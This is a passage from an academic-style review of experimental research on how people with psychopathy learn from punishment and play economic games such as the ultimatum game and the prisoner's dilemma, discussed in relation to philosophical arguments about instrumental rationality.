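The American psychologist David Lykken published the first of these experiments in 1957. Jurjako and Malatesti describe his "mental maze", a series of 20 decision points with four levers at each. One lever moved the participant on to the next point. The other three were wrong, and one of them also gave an electric shock. Random mistakes would bring a shock a third of the time, but someone who learned from the shocks would increasingly make only the harmless mistakes. People with psychopathy were worse than others at avoiding the shock levers. Psychologists use the term "passive avoidance" for learning to hold back from a punished response.

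Lykken's result suggested that people with psychopathy feel little fear. A shock makes most people nervous about the lever that gave it, but according to the low-fear theory, it makes people with psychopathy much less nervous.

*Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (Newman and Kosson, 1986) cites a 1970 study in which people with psychopathy did worse than others when mistakes led to shocks, but not when mistakes cost money. We would expect this if they learn well enough from penalties they mind. But when Newman and Kosson gave 60 prisoners a task in which they could win money, the psychopathic prisoners had trouble avoiding punished responses. They did as well as the others when the task had punishments but no rewards. Whether people with psychopathy learn to avoid a loss may therefore depend on whether they are also pursuing a gain.

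### Newman's card game

In 1987 the psychologist Joseph Newman and two colleagues introduced a card game in which the player is likely to win at first but likely to lose later. The player starts with 10 chips, each worth money, and before every card he can play or quit for good. A picture card or an ace wins him a chip, and a number card loses him one. The chance of losing goes up by 10 percentage points after every ten cards.

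Suppose that one of the first ten cards is a loser. Then all of the last ten are losers, which fits Jurjako and Malatesti's remark that nobody who plays all 100 cards can win. The game goes like this:

| Cards | Losing cards | Change in chips | Chips held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1 | +8 | 18 |
| 11–20 | 2 | +6 | 24 |
| 21–30 | 3 | +4 | 28 |
| 31–40 | 4 | +2 | 30 |
| 41–50 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| 51–60 | 6 | −2 | 28 |
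| 61–70 | 7 | −4 | 24 |
| 71–80 | 8 | −6 | 18 |
| 81–90 | 9 | −8 | 10 |
| 91–100 | 10 | −10 | 0 |

A player does best to stop after 40 or 50 cards, when he has 30 chips. If he plays through the whole pack, he loses all 30, including the 10 he started with. Newman and other researchers found that adults with psychopathy, and children with psychopathic tendencies, kept playing longer than other people.

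Playing past card 50 isn't necessarily foolish, because nobody tells the player the odds. Six of cards 51 to 60 are losers, but even if the odds were still fifty-fifty, he would see at least six losers in ten cards about 38% of the time. If he waits until card 70 to be sure, he loses only 6 of his 30 chips. Still playing at card 90 is much harder to defend, since 24 of the last 30 cards were losers.

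In another version of the game, players could see their net earnings and had to pause before each choice. Psychopathic players then did as well as anyone else.

### When the rules change

In response reversal tasks, a choice that used to be right becomes wrong. Mitchell, Colledge and colleagues (2002), in *Risky decisions and response reversal*, gave such a task to 42 prisoners in London. Half scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, and half scored below 20. The men chose between two shapes on a screen and saw the word "correct" or "incorrect". After eight correct answers in a row, the task moved to its next stage without warning, and in some stages the other shape became the right one. Near the end, the men had to choose by the lines drawn over the shapes instead of by the shapes themselves.

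The psychopathic men learned the original rules about as well as the other men. They averaged 3.1 errors on the first reversal, compared with 0.9 for the others, and 3.9 errors on the last, compared with 0.3. The groups did equally well on the two reversals in between. The psychopathic men's scores on the last reversal varied so much that a few of them probably made most of the errors. This is evidence that some psychopathic prisoners have trouble with some reversals, but it doesn't show that they generally can't adjust when rules change.

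A larger study supports the link. Dargis, Wolf and Koenigs (2016), in *Reversal Learning Deficits in Criminal Offenders*, tested 114 male prisoners and found that the more psychopathic ones made more reversal errors. Men who were high in psychopathy and had suffered extensive maltreatment as children made the most errors.

Instructions also seem to affect how well people with psychopathy adjust when a pattern they have learned changes. *Reversal deficits in individuals with psychopathy in explicit but not implicit learning conditions* (Brazil, Maes and colleagues, 2013) compared offenders with psychopathy with healthy volunteers on a task in which cues helped to predict the right response, then changed their meaning. When the researchers didn't mention that there was anything to learn, the offenders adjusted to the change as well as the volunteers did. When the researchers told people to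 look for the pattern, the offenders learned it normally but did worse than the volunteers after it changed. The volunteers weren't offenders, so the difference may be partly due to crime, prison or drugs.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

The best-known test of learning from losses is the Iowa Gambling Task, which researchers designed for patients with damage to the front of the brain. Players make 100 choices from four decks of cards. Every card wins something, but some cards also carry a loss. In Mitchell and colleagues' version, ten cards from each deck come to this:

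| Deck | Winnings | Losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | Five, of $150 to $350 each, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $1,000 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $500 | Several, of $25 to $75 each, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $500 | One of $250 | +$250 |

A player who took all 100 cards from decks A and B would lose $2,500, and one who took them all from C and D would win $2,500. Deck B is especially misleading because, if its one loss is equally likely to be anywhere in the ten cards, a player has an even chance of seeing only $100 wins in the first five.

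Mitchell and colleagues gave the task to 20 psychopathic prisoners and 20 others. The others gradually moved away from the bad decks, but the psychopathic men showed much less sign of doing so. The difference in how the groups changed over time was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers expected. The men played for pretend money and got nothing for taking part, so they could keep picking the exciting bad decks without losing real money.

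Two earlier studies had found no difference between psychopathic people and others. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that the researchers hadn't told players that some decks were worse, so players may have treated the game as pure luck. This explanation is reasonable, but later evidence doesn't support it well. *Psychopathy and Decision-Making* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which researchers told prisoners that some decks might be better than others, and the more psychopathic prisoners made better choices.

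Jones, Hewson and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Decision-Making in Offender Populations*, pooled four studies in which offenders with psychopathy or other personality disorders chose cards from good and bad decks. A player's score is the number of cards taken from good decks minus the number taken from bad ones. The offenders scored 1.7 points higher than the comparison groups (95% confidence interval −4.7 to 8.2), which is no evidence of a deficit. However, the reviewers couldn't get the data from a study in which psychopathic reoffenders failed to move to the better decks, so they had to leave it out.

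Yao and colleagues also gave the task to 60 male prisoners in China, who filled in a questionnaire about egocentric, callous and antisocial traits. None of these traits was related to how well the men did. But on average the men took about 46 cards from the good decks and 54 from the bad ones, which is slightly worse than choosing at random. If hardly anyone learned the task, the study couldn't show whether psychopathy makes it harder to learn.

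The evidence from the Iowa task is therefore much weaker than philosophers who cite it tend to think, though the evidence from reversal tasks is better.

### Fear, attention or emotional learning

Newman rejected the low-fear theory in favour of a theory about attention, which he called the response modulation hypothesis. Most people pursuing a goal automatically notice signs that they are doing badly. Newman thought that people with psychopathy have trouble shifting their attention to such signs, so that a man concentrating on winning chips doesn't notice how many he is losing. This explains why he does better when the game makes him pause and shows him his earnings, and why he can avoid punishments when there are no rewards to distract him.

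Narrow attention should sometimes be an advantage, and some evidence suggests that it is. In one experiment that Jurjako and Malatesti describe, people had to respond to a target letter and ignore the letters on either side of it. When a cue showed in advance where the target would be, the neighbouring letters distracted psychopathic participants less than other people. When the cue also drew attention to the neighbouring letters, both groups were about equally distracted.

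James Blair, who ran the 1995 study of moral rules, thinks the problem is emotional learning. On his theory, the amygdala links things to the rewards and punishments that have come with them, and areas at the front of the brain use these links to choose between options. If the links are weak, a person can see that he has just lost money and still not learn to treat the card as bad.

The theories disagree about rewards. The low-fear theory gives no reason to expect that people with psychopathy will be bad at learning from rewards, and one version of it says that they might even be better than average. Blair's theory allows that they could be bad at learning from both. Blair, Morton and colleagues (2006), in *Impaired decision-making on the basis of both reward and punishment information*, tested this with pictures of ten objects, such as a duck, a fork and a shoe. Each object was worth a fixed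 number of points, from a gain of 1,600 to a loss of 1,600, and the prisoners had to find out the values by choosing between pairs. If both objects in a pair lost points, the right choice was the one that lost less. Here is how often each group chose the worse object:

| Pair | 21 psychopathic men | 19 other men |
|---|---|---|
| Two gains | 13.3% | 8.4% |
| A gain and a loss | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Two losses | 22.4% | 8.9% |

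The psychopathic men did worse on every kind of pair, and by far the worst when both objects lost points. Boredom would presumably have affected all three kinds of pair, so it doesn't explain this pattern well. The psychopathic men's errors when both objects won points are a problem for the simple low-fear theory. Blair and colleagues think these errors count against Newman's theory too, because those pairs involved no punishment to overlook. But their own theory led them to expect that the psychopathic men would respond differently from the others to how far apart the two values were, and they found no such difference.

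Mitchell and colleagues also argued against Newman that the psychopathic men were worse at reversals but not significantly worse at switching from shapes to lines, which requires a shift of attention. However, the psychopathic men averaged 8.0 errors on that switch, compared with 5.3 for the other men. This gap is slightly larger than the one on the first reversal, and it fell short of significance only because scores varied so much, so it would be unwise to conclude that their attention was normal.

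Brazil and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with Newman's account. Asking people to watch for a pattern ought to make it the focus of their attention, yet that was when the offenders did badly. However, *Overburdening associations* (2024) supports the idea that demands on attention matter. It reports that learning problems may depend on how much information people have to process, and that they can appear when people first learn a rule as well as when the rule reverses.

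Fear, attention and emotional learning could all be involved, probably in different proportions in different people. The low-fear theory looks the least adequate on its own, because it doesn't explain the trouble with rewards or the effect of making people pause.

### Which traits are involved

Several studies link weak learning from punishment to callousness, whereas poor planning goes mostly with the reckless side of psychopathy.

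In Blair and colleagues' experiment, errors on pairs of losses correlated at 0.44 with Factor 1 and 0.41 with Factor 2. When the researchers put both factors into one statistical model, only Factor 1 helped predict the errors. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because they had chosen men with either very high or very low total scores. Most of the men would therefore have been high on both factors or low on both, which makes it hard to separate the two factors' effects in a group of 40.

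Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, dealt with this problem better. From 411 Japanese students, they picked one group with high scores for callous and manipulative traits and one with low scores, and made sure the two groups were similar in impulsiveness. The 43 students in the final analysis had to learn whether to press a key for each of four patterns. They could win 10 yen with two of the patterns and lose 10 yen with the other two. The right response led to the better result 80% of the time.

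The two groups made about the same number of errors. To look for differences in how they learned, the researchers fitted a mathematical model to each student's choices. In simplified form, it says that after each result a person revises what he expects from an action like this:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (result − old expectation)

Suppose a student expects to lose 5 yen on average when he presses the key for a certain pattern. He presses it and loses nothing, which is 5 yen better than he expected. If his learning rate is 0.4, he now expects to lose 3 yen next time. If it is 0.1, he expects to lose 4.5 yen, so he is slower to learn that pressing the key is safe.

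The students high in callous and manipulative traits had a lower learning rate when they avoided a loss they had expected. This partly fits the low-fear theory, since someone who isn't worried about a loss won't feel much relief at escaping it. *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences and a preliminary test* reports a partly similar result, but describes its sample as too small to support firm conclusions about psychopathy.

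A low learning rate isn't necessarily a fault. When the odds stay the same, as they did here, it can be sensible to change one's mind only a little after each result. In Oba and colleagues' study, students with the lower rate did as well as others did with a higher one.

Dimana Atanassova has led two studies that used painful punishments. In one, *Diminished pain sensitivity mediates the relationship between psychopathic traits and reduced learning* (Atanassova, Mathys and colleagues, 2024), 111 volunteers with no record of offending made choices that sometimes led to pain. Those with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to pain. Among people with higher pain tolerance, those who scored higher on general psychopathy returned more quickly to the associations they had learned first. The link was with psychopathy as a whole, so we can't tell whether callousness or recklessness was responsible.

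The second study, Atanassova, Oosterman and colleagues (2025), *Exploring when to exploit*, did separate the traits. In this one, 108 volunteers repeatedly chose between staying with an option they knew and trying another, as an animal does when it looks for food. They won and lost money in one condition. In the other, they got rewards chosen to suit them personally and painful shocks that the researchers had adjusted for each person. Three sets of traits had different effects:

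- People with more affective traits, such as callousness, learned abnormally from painful punishments and reacted to them with less surprise, according to the researchers' model.
- People with more interpersonal traits, such as charm and manipulativeness, learned less from the personalised rewards.
- People with more antisocial traits expected the odds to change more than they really did when the rewards and punishments were the more powerful ones.

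Dolan (2025), in *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning*, adds that the callous volunteers learned more than others from personalised rewards. Atanassova says people lacking empathy "didn't react much to punishment". She thinks manipulative people, by contrast, responded well to painful punishments but seemed unmotivated by rewards.

This is some of the clearest evidence against blaming recklessness alone, because callousness had its own connection with punishment. *A neurocognitive model of early onset persistent and desistant antisocial behavior* similarly summarizes earlier research as suggesting that callous traits go mainly with trouble learning from punishments and losses, not from rewards. But the volunteers in Atanassova's studies came from the general public and described their own personalities, so probably few were as callous as Mitchell's prisoners.

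Callousness may also make it harder to learn from someone whose reliability changes. In *Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts*, Driessen, Diaconescu and colleagues (2025) had 86 volunteers guess the colour of a card after watching a video of a man recommending one. His advice was reliable in some parts of the experiment and changeable in others. When it was changeable, people with more affective psychopathic traits guessed slightly less accurately (a correlation of −0.25), and the correlations for interpersonal and antisocial traits were similar. There was no such correlation when the changes were in the cards instead of the advice. The researchers tested 35 overlapping correlations between traits and accuracy, so a few results as weak as these could easily be due to chance.

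### Whether poor learners are irrational

Maibom argues that people with psychopathy want to do well, that avoiding the shock levers and the bad decks is necessary for doing well, and that they fail to will this means. This would make them instrumentally irrational.

Jurjako and Malatesti reply that nobody can be blamed for not willing a means he hasn't noticed, and they support this by comparing people with psychopathy to a colour-blind woman in a reversal task. She has to respond to a yellow circle and avoid a red square, but she can't see the square against the green background. She does fine until the rule reverses and the square becomes the right choice, and then she makes more mistakes than other people. Her reasoning is as good as theirs, but she can't see what she would need to reason about. They think Newman's and Blair's theories both place the problem in psychopathy at the same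 stage, where a person takes in information, rather than where he turns what he knows into action.

When people make a mistake, the brain produces an early electrical signal that reflects automatic detection of the mistake and a later one that reflects conscious recognition of it. In a 2009 study by Brazil and others, violent offenders with psychopathy had a normal early signal but a weaker later one, which suggests that they were less aware of their mistakes.

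The low-fear theory leads to a different defence of the psychopath's rationality. If a shock hardly bothers a man, he can know exactly which lever gives it and still have little reason to avoid it. The same would be true if he were less sensitive to pain. He is coherent because he minds the shock less than others do. This defence works less well for losses of money, and for shocks that researchers have adjusted to each person's tolerance.

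One problem with Jurjako and Malatesti's reply is that Blair's theory doesn't obviously imply that a person is unaware of anything. Like Damasio's patient Elliot, a man might be able to tell you that deck B loses money and have no bad feeling about it. If he wants to win and knows that B is a losing deck but keeps choosing it, he is failing to use a means that is available to him.

The other problem is that psychopathic players stop in time when they have to pause and can see their earnings, so their failure in the original game isn't like a blind man's inability to see the colour of an apple. Jurjako and Malatesti answer that the easier version of the game uses different mental mechanisms, so doing well at it doesn't show that a player could have noticed his losses in the original. This seems too generous, since it would excuse almost anyone who does better when he pays attention. Still,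 a player who doesn't bother to check his earnings is being careless about evidence, not ignoring a means he knows about, so this objection doesn't rescue Maibom's argument as she stated it.

Jurjako and Malatesti sensibly propose settling the matter by asking people during the task what they think is going on. Studies of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex have already shown how informative this can be. After a reversal, some patients said "they've switched!" and went on making the old choice. A few told themselves what to do and then didn't do it. If people with psychopathy did the same, and still wanted to win, that would be good evidence of instrumental irrationality. If they were surprised to learn that the rule had changed, Jurjako and Malatesti would be right.

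### Gambling with known odds

A defender of Maibom doesn't have to wait for that experiment, because some gambling tasks show players the odds. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players see ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet on the colour of the box that hides a token. If six boxes are red and four are blue, red is the better guess, and players have nothing to learn from experience.

De Brito, Viding and colleagues (2013), in *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, compared 17 violent offenders who had both antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy with 28 who had the disorder without psychopathy. As Jones and colleagues describe the results, both groups made worse decisions than 21 non-offenders, but all three groups took longer to decide as the odds got worse. Jones and colleagues infer that the offenders knew their risk of losing was rising but didn't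 change their behaviour. This is the best available reply to Jurjako and Malatesti, because the offenders' slower decisions make it hard to claim that they couldn't see the risk.

This doesn't quite prove irrationality. Taking longer shows that a man noticed the odds, but not that he worked out the better bet and then rejected it. He may also have enjoyed the occasional long shot. More importantly, the offenders with psychopathy decided much as those without it did. In another study that Jones and colleagues review, psychopathic patients did worse than healthy volunteers only in some conditions of the task, while patients with other personality disorders did worse in nearly all of them.

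Yao and colleagues' prisoners also played a dice game with known odds. Before each throw, a player could bet 1,000 points on one number, 500 on two, 200 on three or 100 on four. If a player wins or loses the amount he bet, betting on one number loses an average of 667 points a throw, and betting on four gains 33. The researchers explained the rules in advance, so a man who kept betting on one number wasn't doing so because nobody had told him the odds. He might have been bad at arithmetic, though, since most of the men had left school by the end of junior high.

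Men with more antisocial traits made riskier bets (the traits had a correlation of −0.35 with safe play). Callousness and egocentricity had no significant relationship with betting. So the people who most clearly pass up an option they can see is better are antisocial offenders in general, and neither study found that callousness made them more likely to do so. But with only 17 psychopathic men in one study and 60 prisoners in the other, the studies could easily have missed a modest effect of callousness.

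## Psychopathy in bargaining and cooperation games

Economists often model people as homo economicus, an imaginary person who wants only his own gain and correctly works out how to get it. In the earlier formula, he has w = 0 and his payoff is money, which makes him one kind of rational psychopath. Callous people seem the most likely to resemble him in real life, so psychologists have tested them with simple games for money, in which it is easy to calculate what a purely selfish player would do.

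### What a purely selfish player would do

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money, say $10, and the other has to take whatever he is given. A purely selfish player keeps all $10.

In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse. The proposer offers a split, and if the responder rejects it, neither of them gets anything. A selfish responder accepts any offer above zero, because $1 is better than nothing. A selfish proposer has a harder problem, since many real responders turn down low offers. Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman (2010), in *Economic decision-making in psychopathy*, report how often 47 prisoners in Wisconsin accepted each offer, which lets us work out what a proposer facing them would earn on average:

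| Offer | Acceptance rate | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 98% | $4.90 |
| $4 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 83% | $5.81 |
| $2 | 56% | $4.48 |
| $1 | 52% | $4.68 |

A selfish proposer who knew these rates would offer $3.

Gauthier used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that cooperating is in a person's interest. *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* (Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues, 2021) reports how Greek prisoners played a version of the game. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 9 and the other gets 1. As in Gauthier's version, a selfish person who plays only once defects.

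Playing repeatedly is different, because the other player can retaliate. Suppose the game lasts 20 rounds and the partner plays "tit for tat", which means that he cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. Someone who always defects gets 9 once and 3 nineteen times, for a total of 66. Someone who always cooperates gets 140, and someone who cooperates until the last round and then defects gets 142. So a selfish player who understands his partner behaves almost exactly like a kind one. (Two selfish players who both know when the game ends, and know that they are both selfish and rational, do much worse. Each will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning takes them back to the first round.)

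### Accepting and rejecting unfair offers

The best evidence that psychopathic people resemble homo economicus comes from Osumi and Ohira's 2010 ultimatum game study of students. According to *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression*, people with strong psychopathic tendencies accepted more unfair offers than others did. Someone who isn't insulted by a low offer can take the money. Osumi and Ohira also measured skin conductance, and they suggested that weak emotional reactions might sometimes help people adapt to their social environment.

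In the same year, Koenigs and colleagues found the opposite in a study of 47 prisoners. Twelve scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, and the researchers divided them into six with low anxiety ("primary" psychopaths) and six with high anxiety ("secondary" psychopaths). They compared both groups with 22 prisoners who scored 20 or less. Each man responded to 19 offers, supposedly from prisoners in another state, and the researchers paid him for a random selection of his decisions.

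The primary psychopaths accepted 63% of the $3 offers, 17% of the $2 offers and 10% of the $1 offers. Each man received five offers of each amount, worth $30 in total, and at these rates he would have taken less than $12 of that. None of the six primary psychopaths accepted every offer, compared with four of the six secondary psychopaths and 12 of the 22 ordinary prisoners. By this test, the ordinary prisoners behaved much more like homo economicus than the primary psychopaths did.

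The same men then chose how to split $10 with another player. The primary psychopaths offered 52% on average when the other player could refuse (the ultimatum game) and 25% when he couldn't (the dictator game). They seem to have understood the threat of rejection, although they offered more than they needed to. The other prisoners made similar offers in the ultimatum game, but most gave away half in the dictator game too. Only one of the six primary psychopaths did so.

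Neither simple selfishness nor a steady wish to harm strangers can explain these figures. Rejecting a $1 offer costs the responder $1 and the proposer $9, so under the formula an agent rejects it only if w is below −1/9. But an agent with a negative w would give nothing in the dictator game. The six men gave $15 between them, in whole dollars, and only one gave as much as $5, so at least four must have given something. Their attitude to strangers apparently changed when a stranger treated them badly.

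Koenigs and colleagues think the men got angry and had trouble controlling it. They point out that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the kind of damage Damasio's patient Elliot had, rejected unfair offers about as often. They also mention that money promised for later may have seemed unreal. In another study, patients with this damage rejected many unfair offers when the money was only a number, but accepted them at a normal rate when they could see the money.

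The differences were statistically significant, but six men is a very small group. Callousness didn't explain the result, since neither Factor 1 nor Factor 2 was significantly correlated with any decision in the games across all 47 prisoners.

Later studies haven't settled the matter. Vieira, Almeida and colleagues (2014), in *Distinct neural activation patterns underlie economic decisions*, scanned the brains of 35 adults from the general public while they played the ultimatum game. High scorers on psychopathy rejected unfair offers as often as low scorers did, but rated them as less unfair. Fairness ratings predicted which offers people would accept only among low scorers. Vieira and colleagues suggest that high scorers reject offers out of frustration rather than on principle, which is close to what Koenigs and colleagues proposed.

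Jones and colleagues describe a study in which 18 offenders with psychopathy responded much as 18 healthy men did, while 14 offenders without psychopathy responded differently from both groups. In *Bargaining with the devil*, Berg, Lilienfeld and Waldman (2013) asked 210 students to imagine receiving offers. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to reject an offer of $3 out of $10 (a correlation of 0.21), but not an offer of $1, which 76% of all the students rejected.

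Osumi and Ohira's result is the exception. The other studies found that psychopathic people rejected unfair offers about as often as other people, or more often. Results may differ between students and prisoners, or between people with different psychopathic traits, but the samples are too small to show which differences matter.

### Cooperating and defecting

The results for the prisoner's dilemma are more consistent, though an early study found that men with psychopathic traits were no more likely to defect than others, according to *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

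Mokros and colleagues (2008) found the largest difference. They compared psychopathic criminals in high-security psychiatric hospitals with healthy adults in a computer simulation of a social dilemma, and estimated that the psychopaths' odds of defecting were 7.86 times those of the healthy adults. If healthy adults defected 30% of the time, for example, the psychopaths would have defected about 77% of the time. The psychopaths also exploited their counterpart more and earned more. But the comparison group had not committed crimes or lived in secure hospitals, so psychopathy may not account for the whole difference.

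Rilling, Glenn and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy*, studied 30 people from an American university, half of them women. Each believed they were playing 20 rounds with each of two people they had just met, but a computer made the partners' choices. It used a forgiving version of tit for tat that punished a defection 67% of the time.

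In the whole group, psychopathy wasn't significantly related to how often people cooperated. Among the 15 men, those who scored higher on one of the two questionnaires cooperated less often (a correlation of −0.58) and were less likely to keep cooperating after both players had cooperated (−0.64). Scores on the other questionnaire showed no such relationship. Rilling and colleagues report 108 overlapping correlations between psychopathy scores and behaviour in the game, so some of the significant ones could be due to chance.

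High scorers also more often cooperated while their partner defected, specifically after they had provoked him by defecting themselves. Their amygdalas reacted less to this outcome, at least with one type of partner. Rilling and colleagues suggest that such people find retaliation less unpleasant and so don't learn to avoid it. The callous volunteers in Atanassova's experiments similarly reacted less to painful shocks. The scans also suggested that high scorers are inclined to defect and have to make an effort to cooperate. PsyPost's *Brain wave monitoring reveals how psychopathic traits disrupt trust and reward* describes a later brain-wave study that seems to point the other way, since people with psychopathic traits showed intense mental conflict when they held back from cooperating.

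Balafoutas and colleagues had 105 prisoners play several games for real money. In the prisoner's dilemma, 55% cooperated, and defectors scored higher on both the callous and impulsive traits in a psychopathy questionnaire. In a trust game, a sender could settle for €10 each or let a receiver choose between splitting €40 equally and keeping €35, which left the sender €5. About two-thirds of receivers split the money equally. Among receivers who had filled in the questionnaire, the 13 who kept €35 scored higher on callous and manipulative traits than those who shared, but not significantly higher on impulsive ones. In a separate bribery game with other prisoners, the 11 "officials" who took the largest bribe scored higher on both kinds of traits.

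In a German study, *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, Kuper-Smith, Voulgaris and colleagues (2024) gave 35 prisoners a set of games and found no relationship between PCL-R scores and behaviour in any game. Only five of the men scored 25 or more, and the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.4 or above. The money was imaginary, the men were in a therapeutic prison, and the experimenter sat at the table while they decided. They were unusually generous, offering 41% on average in the dictator game.

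A rational psychopath would be generous too if he thought his therapist might hear about it. Balafoutas and colleagues also had the impression that their volunteers doubted the researchers were independent of the prison. Games played in prisons may therefore measure selfishness least accurately in people who are skilled at hiding it.

Psychopathy only weakly predicts how someone will play economic games. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) pooled 770 studies of personality and such games. Kuper-Smith and colleagues note that psychopathy was among the traits most strongly associated with selfish play, but no trait had an average correlation below −0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in how people play.

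It is also unclear whether callousness or recklessness is responsible. In Berg and colleagues' study, coldhearted students kept more in the dictator game, and both coldhearted and impulsive students defected more in ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers considered the traits together, impulsive self-centredness predicted defection better. Curry, Chesters and Viding (2011), in *The psychopath's dilemma*, found that a ruthless, self-serving attitude was most clearly linked to defecting in games played once. The University of Vienna's *New publication from the NBU* reports that offenders in a repeated trust game broke norms of fairness more often than others, but that this was associated with Factor 2 and not with Factor 1, as the researchers had expected. Hauser, Hollerbach and Habermeyer (2023) reviewed 16 studies of offenders in *Social decision-making in highly psychopathic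 offenders* and concluded that the results depend on the task and the traits.

### Whether psychopathic players earn more

*Social economic decision-making and psychopathy*, a meta-analysis, found that people with more psychopathic traits cooperate less, but whether they earn more or less depends on the type of game. The psychopaths in Mokros's study earned more than other people, while the primary psychopaths in Koenigs's study gave up money they could have had.

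A player gains by defecting when the other player can't or doesn't respond. Rilling's forgiving partner didn't retaliate against a third of defections, but defecting was still a bad policy under the Greek payoffs. A player who always defected would earn 9 in the first round and average about 5 in each later one, or about 104 over 20 rounds, compared with 140 for steady cooperation. A selfish player who broke up a cooperative relationship before the last round would be making a mistake.

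The meta-analysis also found that people with more psychopathic traits take the other player's power to retaliate into account as much as anyone else does. This supports the view of psychopaths as selfish calculators, and it fits Koenigs's finding that primary psychopaths halved their offers when the other man couldn't refuse. They could anticipate someone else's anger, even though their own anger cost them money.

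Defections by people high in psychopathy can also leave other people worse off. *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks* reports that over 50 rounds, groups in which half the members were high in psychopathy cooperated less than groups in which every member was low in it.

### People who do play like homo economicus

Dolan (2014), in *Scientists go looking for an actual 'Homo economicus' — and find a few*, describes how Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues looked for homo economicus among 446 adults in the suburbs of Tokyo. Participants played dictator games and a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player either kept his money or gave it all to the other, who received double. If both players started with $10, each would end up with $20 if both gave their money and $10 if both kept it.

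Thirty-one people, or 7%, kept everything in every game. Another 39 gave away at most 15% in the dictator games and cooperated no more than once. The 31 scored higher on intelligence than the other groups, were less impulsive than even the consistent cooperators, and used longer-term strategies. They were manipulative but showed no other signs of psychopathy, such as impulsiveness.

The Tokyo participants who counted as homo economicus are better evidence that a rational psychopath is possible than any of the prisoners are, because they combined consistent selfishness towards strangers with self-control. But we can't conclude that they were callous. In the Tokyo version of the prisoner's dilemma, giving $10 brings the other player $20, so anyone who values a stranger's money less than half as much as their own (w below 1/2) should keep the $10. In the dictator game, anyone whose w is below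 1 should keep everything. A woman could value a stranger's money 40% as much as her own, which is quite kind, and still count as homo economicus. She might also give her friends a much higher weight.

### Telling selfishness from spite and short-sightedness

A person may defect because he wants the money, because he wants the other player to lose, or because he hasn't thought about the next round. In a game played once, all three lead to the same choice, so defection alone doesn't show that someone is calculating his own gain.

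Kuper-Smith and colleagues used a game called No Conflict, which can identify spite. Its payoffs were the same four sums as in their prisoner's dilemma, in a different order:

| Own choice, other's choice | Own payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Own payoff in No Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | €40 | €56 |
| Cooperate, defect | €8 | €24 |
| Defect, cooperate | €56 | €40 |
| Defect, defect | €24 | €8 |

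In No Conflict, a player earns €16 more by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so a selfish player cooperates. Defecting costs the defector €16 and the other player €32, which makes sense only for someone whose w is below −1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone whose w is below 1/2 defects, whether they are mildly kind, indifferent or cruel.

Repeated games against tit for tat can identify short-sightedness, and low ultimatum offers can identify people who are spiteful only when somebody insults them. With these payoffs, five kinds of player would behave as follows:

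| Player | Dilemma, once | No Conflict, once | Dilemma, 20 rounds against tit for tat | Low ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind (w = 1) | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Accepts |
| Selfish, looks ahead | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates until the last round | Accepts |
| Selfish, sees only the current round | Defects | Cooperates | Always defects | Accepts |
| Selfish until insulted, looks ahead | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates until the last round | Rejects |
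| Always spiteful (w = −0.75), looks ahead | Defects | Defects | Cooperates until the last round | Rejects |

No two rows are the same, so a researcher who gave all four tasks to the same callous people could tell which kind of player each most resembled. Asking players what they expect their partner to do would also help. Berg and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which primary psychopaths predicted their partner's next move as well as other people did. Secondary psychopaths were worse at this, and especially bad at foreseeing that their partner would defect in response to their own defection. A player who foresees retaliation, wants the money and defects anyway is a better candidate for irrationality than one who misunderstands the game and doesn't see retaliation coming.

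Existing studies use only parts of this design. Balafoutas and colleagues tested for spite by offering choices such as 4 for each player, or 3.6 for oneself and 2.8 for the other. They classed 21 of the 105 prisoners as spiteful, and these men scored higher than the rest on impulsive traits but not significantly higher on callous ones. However, the test sorted everyone into four types, none of them simply selfish. Some of its choices gave the player 4 either way and changed only the other person's payoff, so a selfish man who happened to pick the lower payoff for the other person might have counted as spiteful.

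In the German prison, a quarter of the men who played No Conflict defected. Kuper-Smith and colleagues suspect that some of them hadn't noticed the payoffs had changed since the previous game, so researchers would need to check that players understood each game before calling anyone spiteful.

Even a player who rejects $2 out of anger isn't necessarily irrational, since he may want revenge more than $2. To find out, researchers could ask him the next day whether he would still reject the offer. If he says he wishes he had taken the money, but then rejects the next low offer too, he is acting against a preference he holds whenever he is calm.

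## Concern for one's own future, and how psychopathic lives go

Hume's sensible knave is honest most of the time because he cares what his neighbours will think of him next year. If he cared only about today, he would have no reason to protect his reputation. A psychopath can be coherent, and so rational, without caring about the future, but one who cares only about the present will seldom achieve much. Some philosophers think that people who don't care about others also tend to neglect their own futures, in which case sensible knaves should be very rare.

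### Later selves and other people

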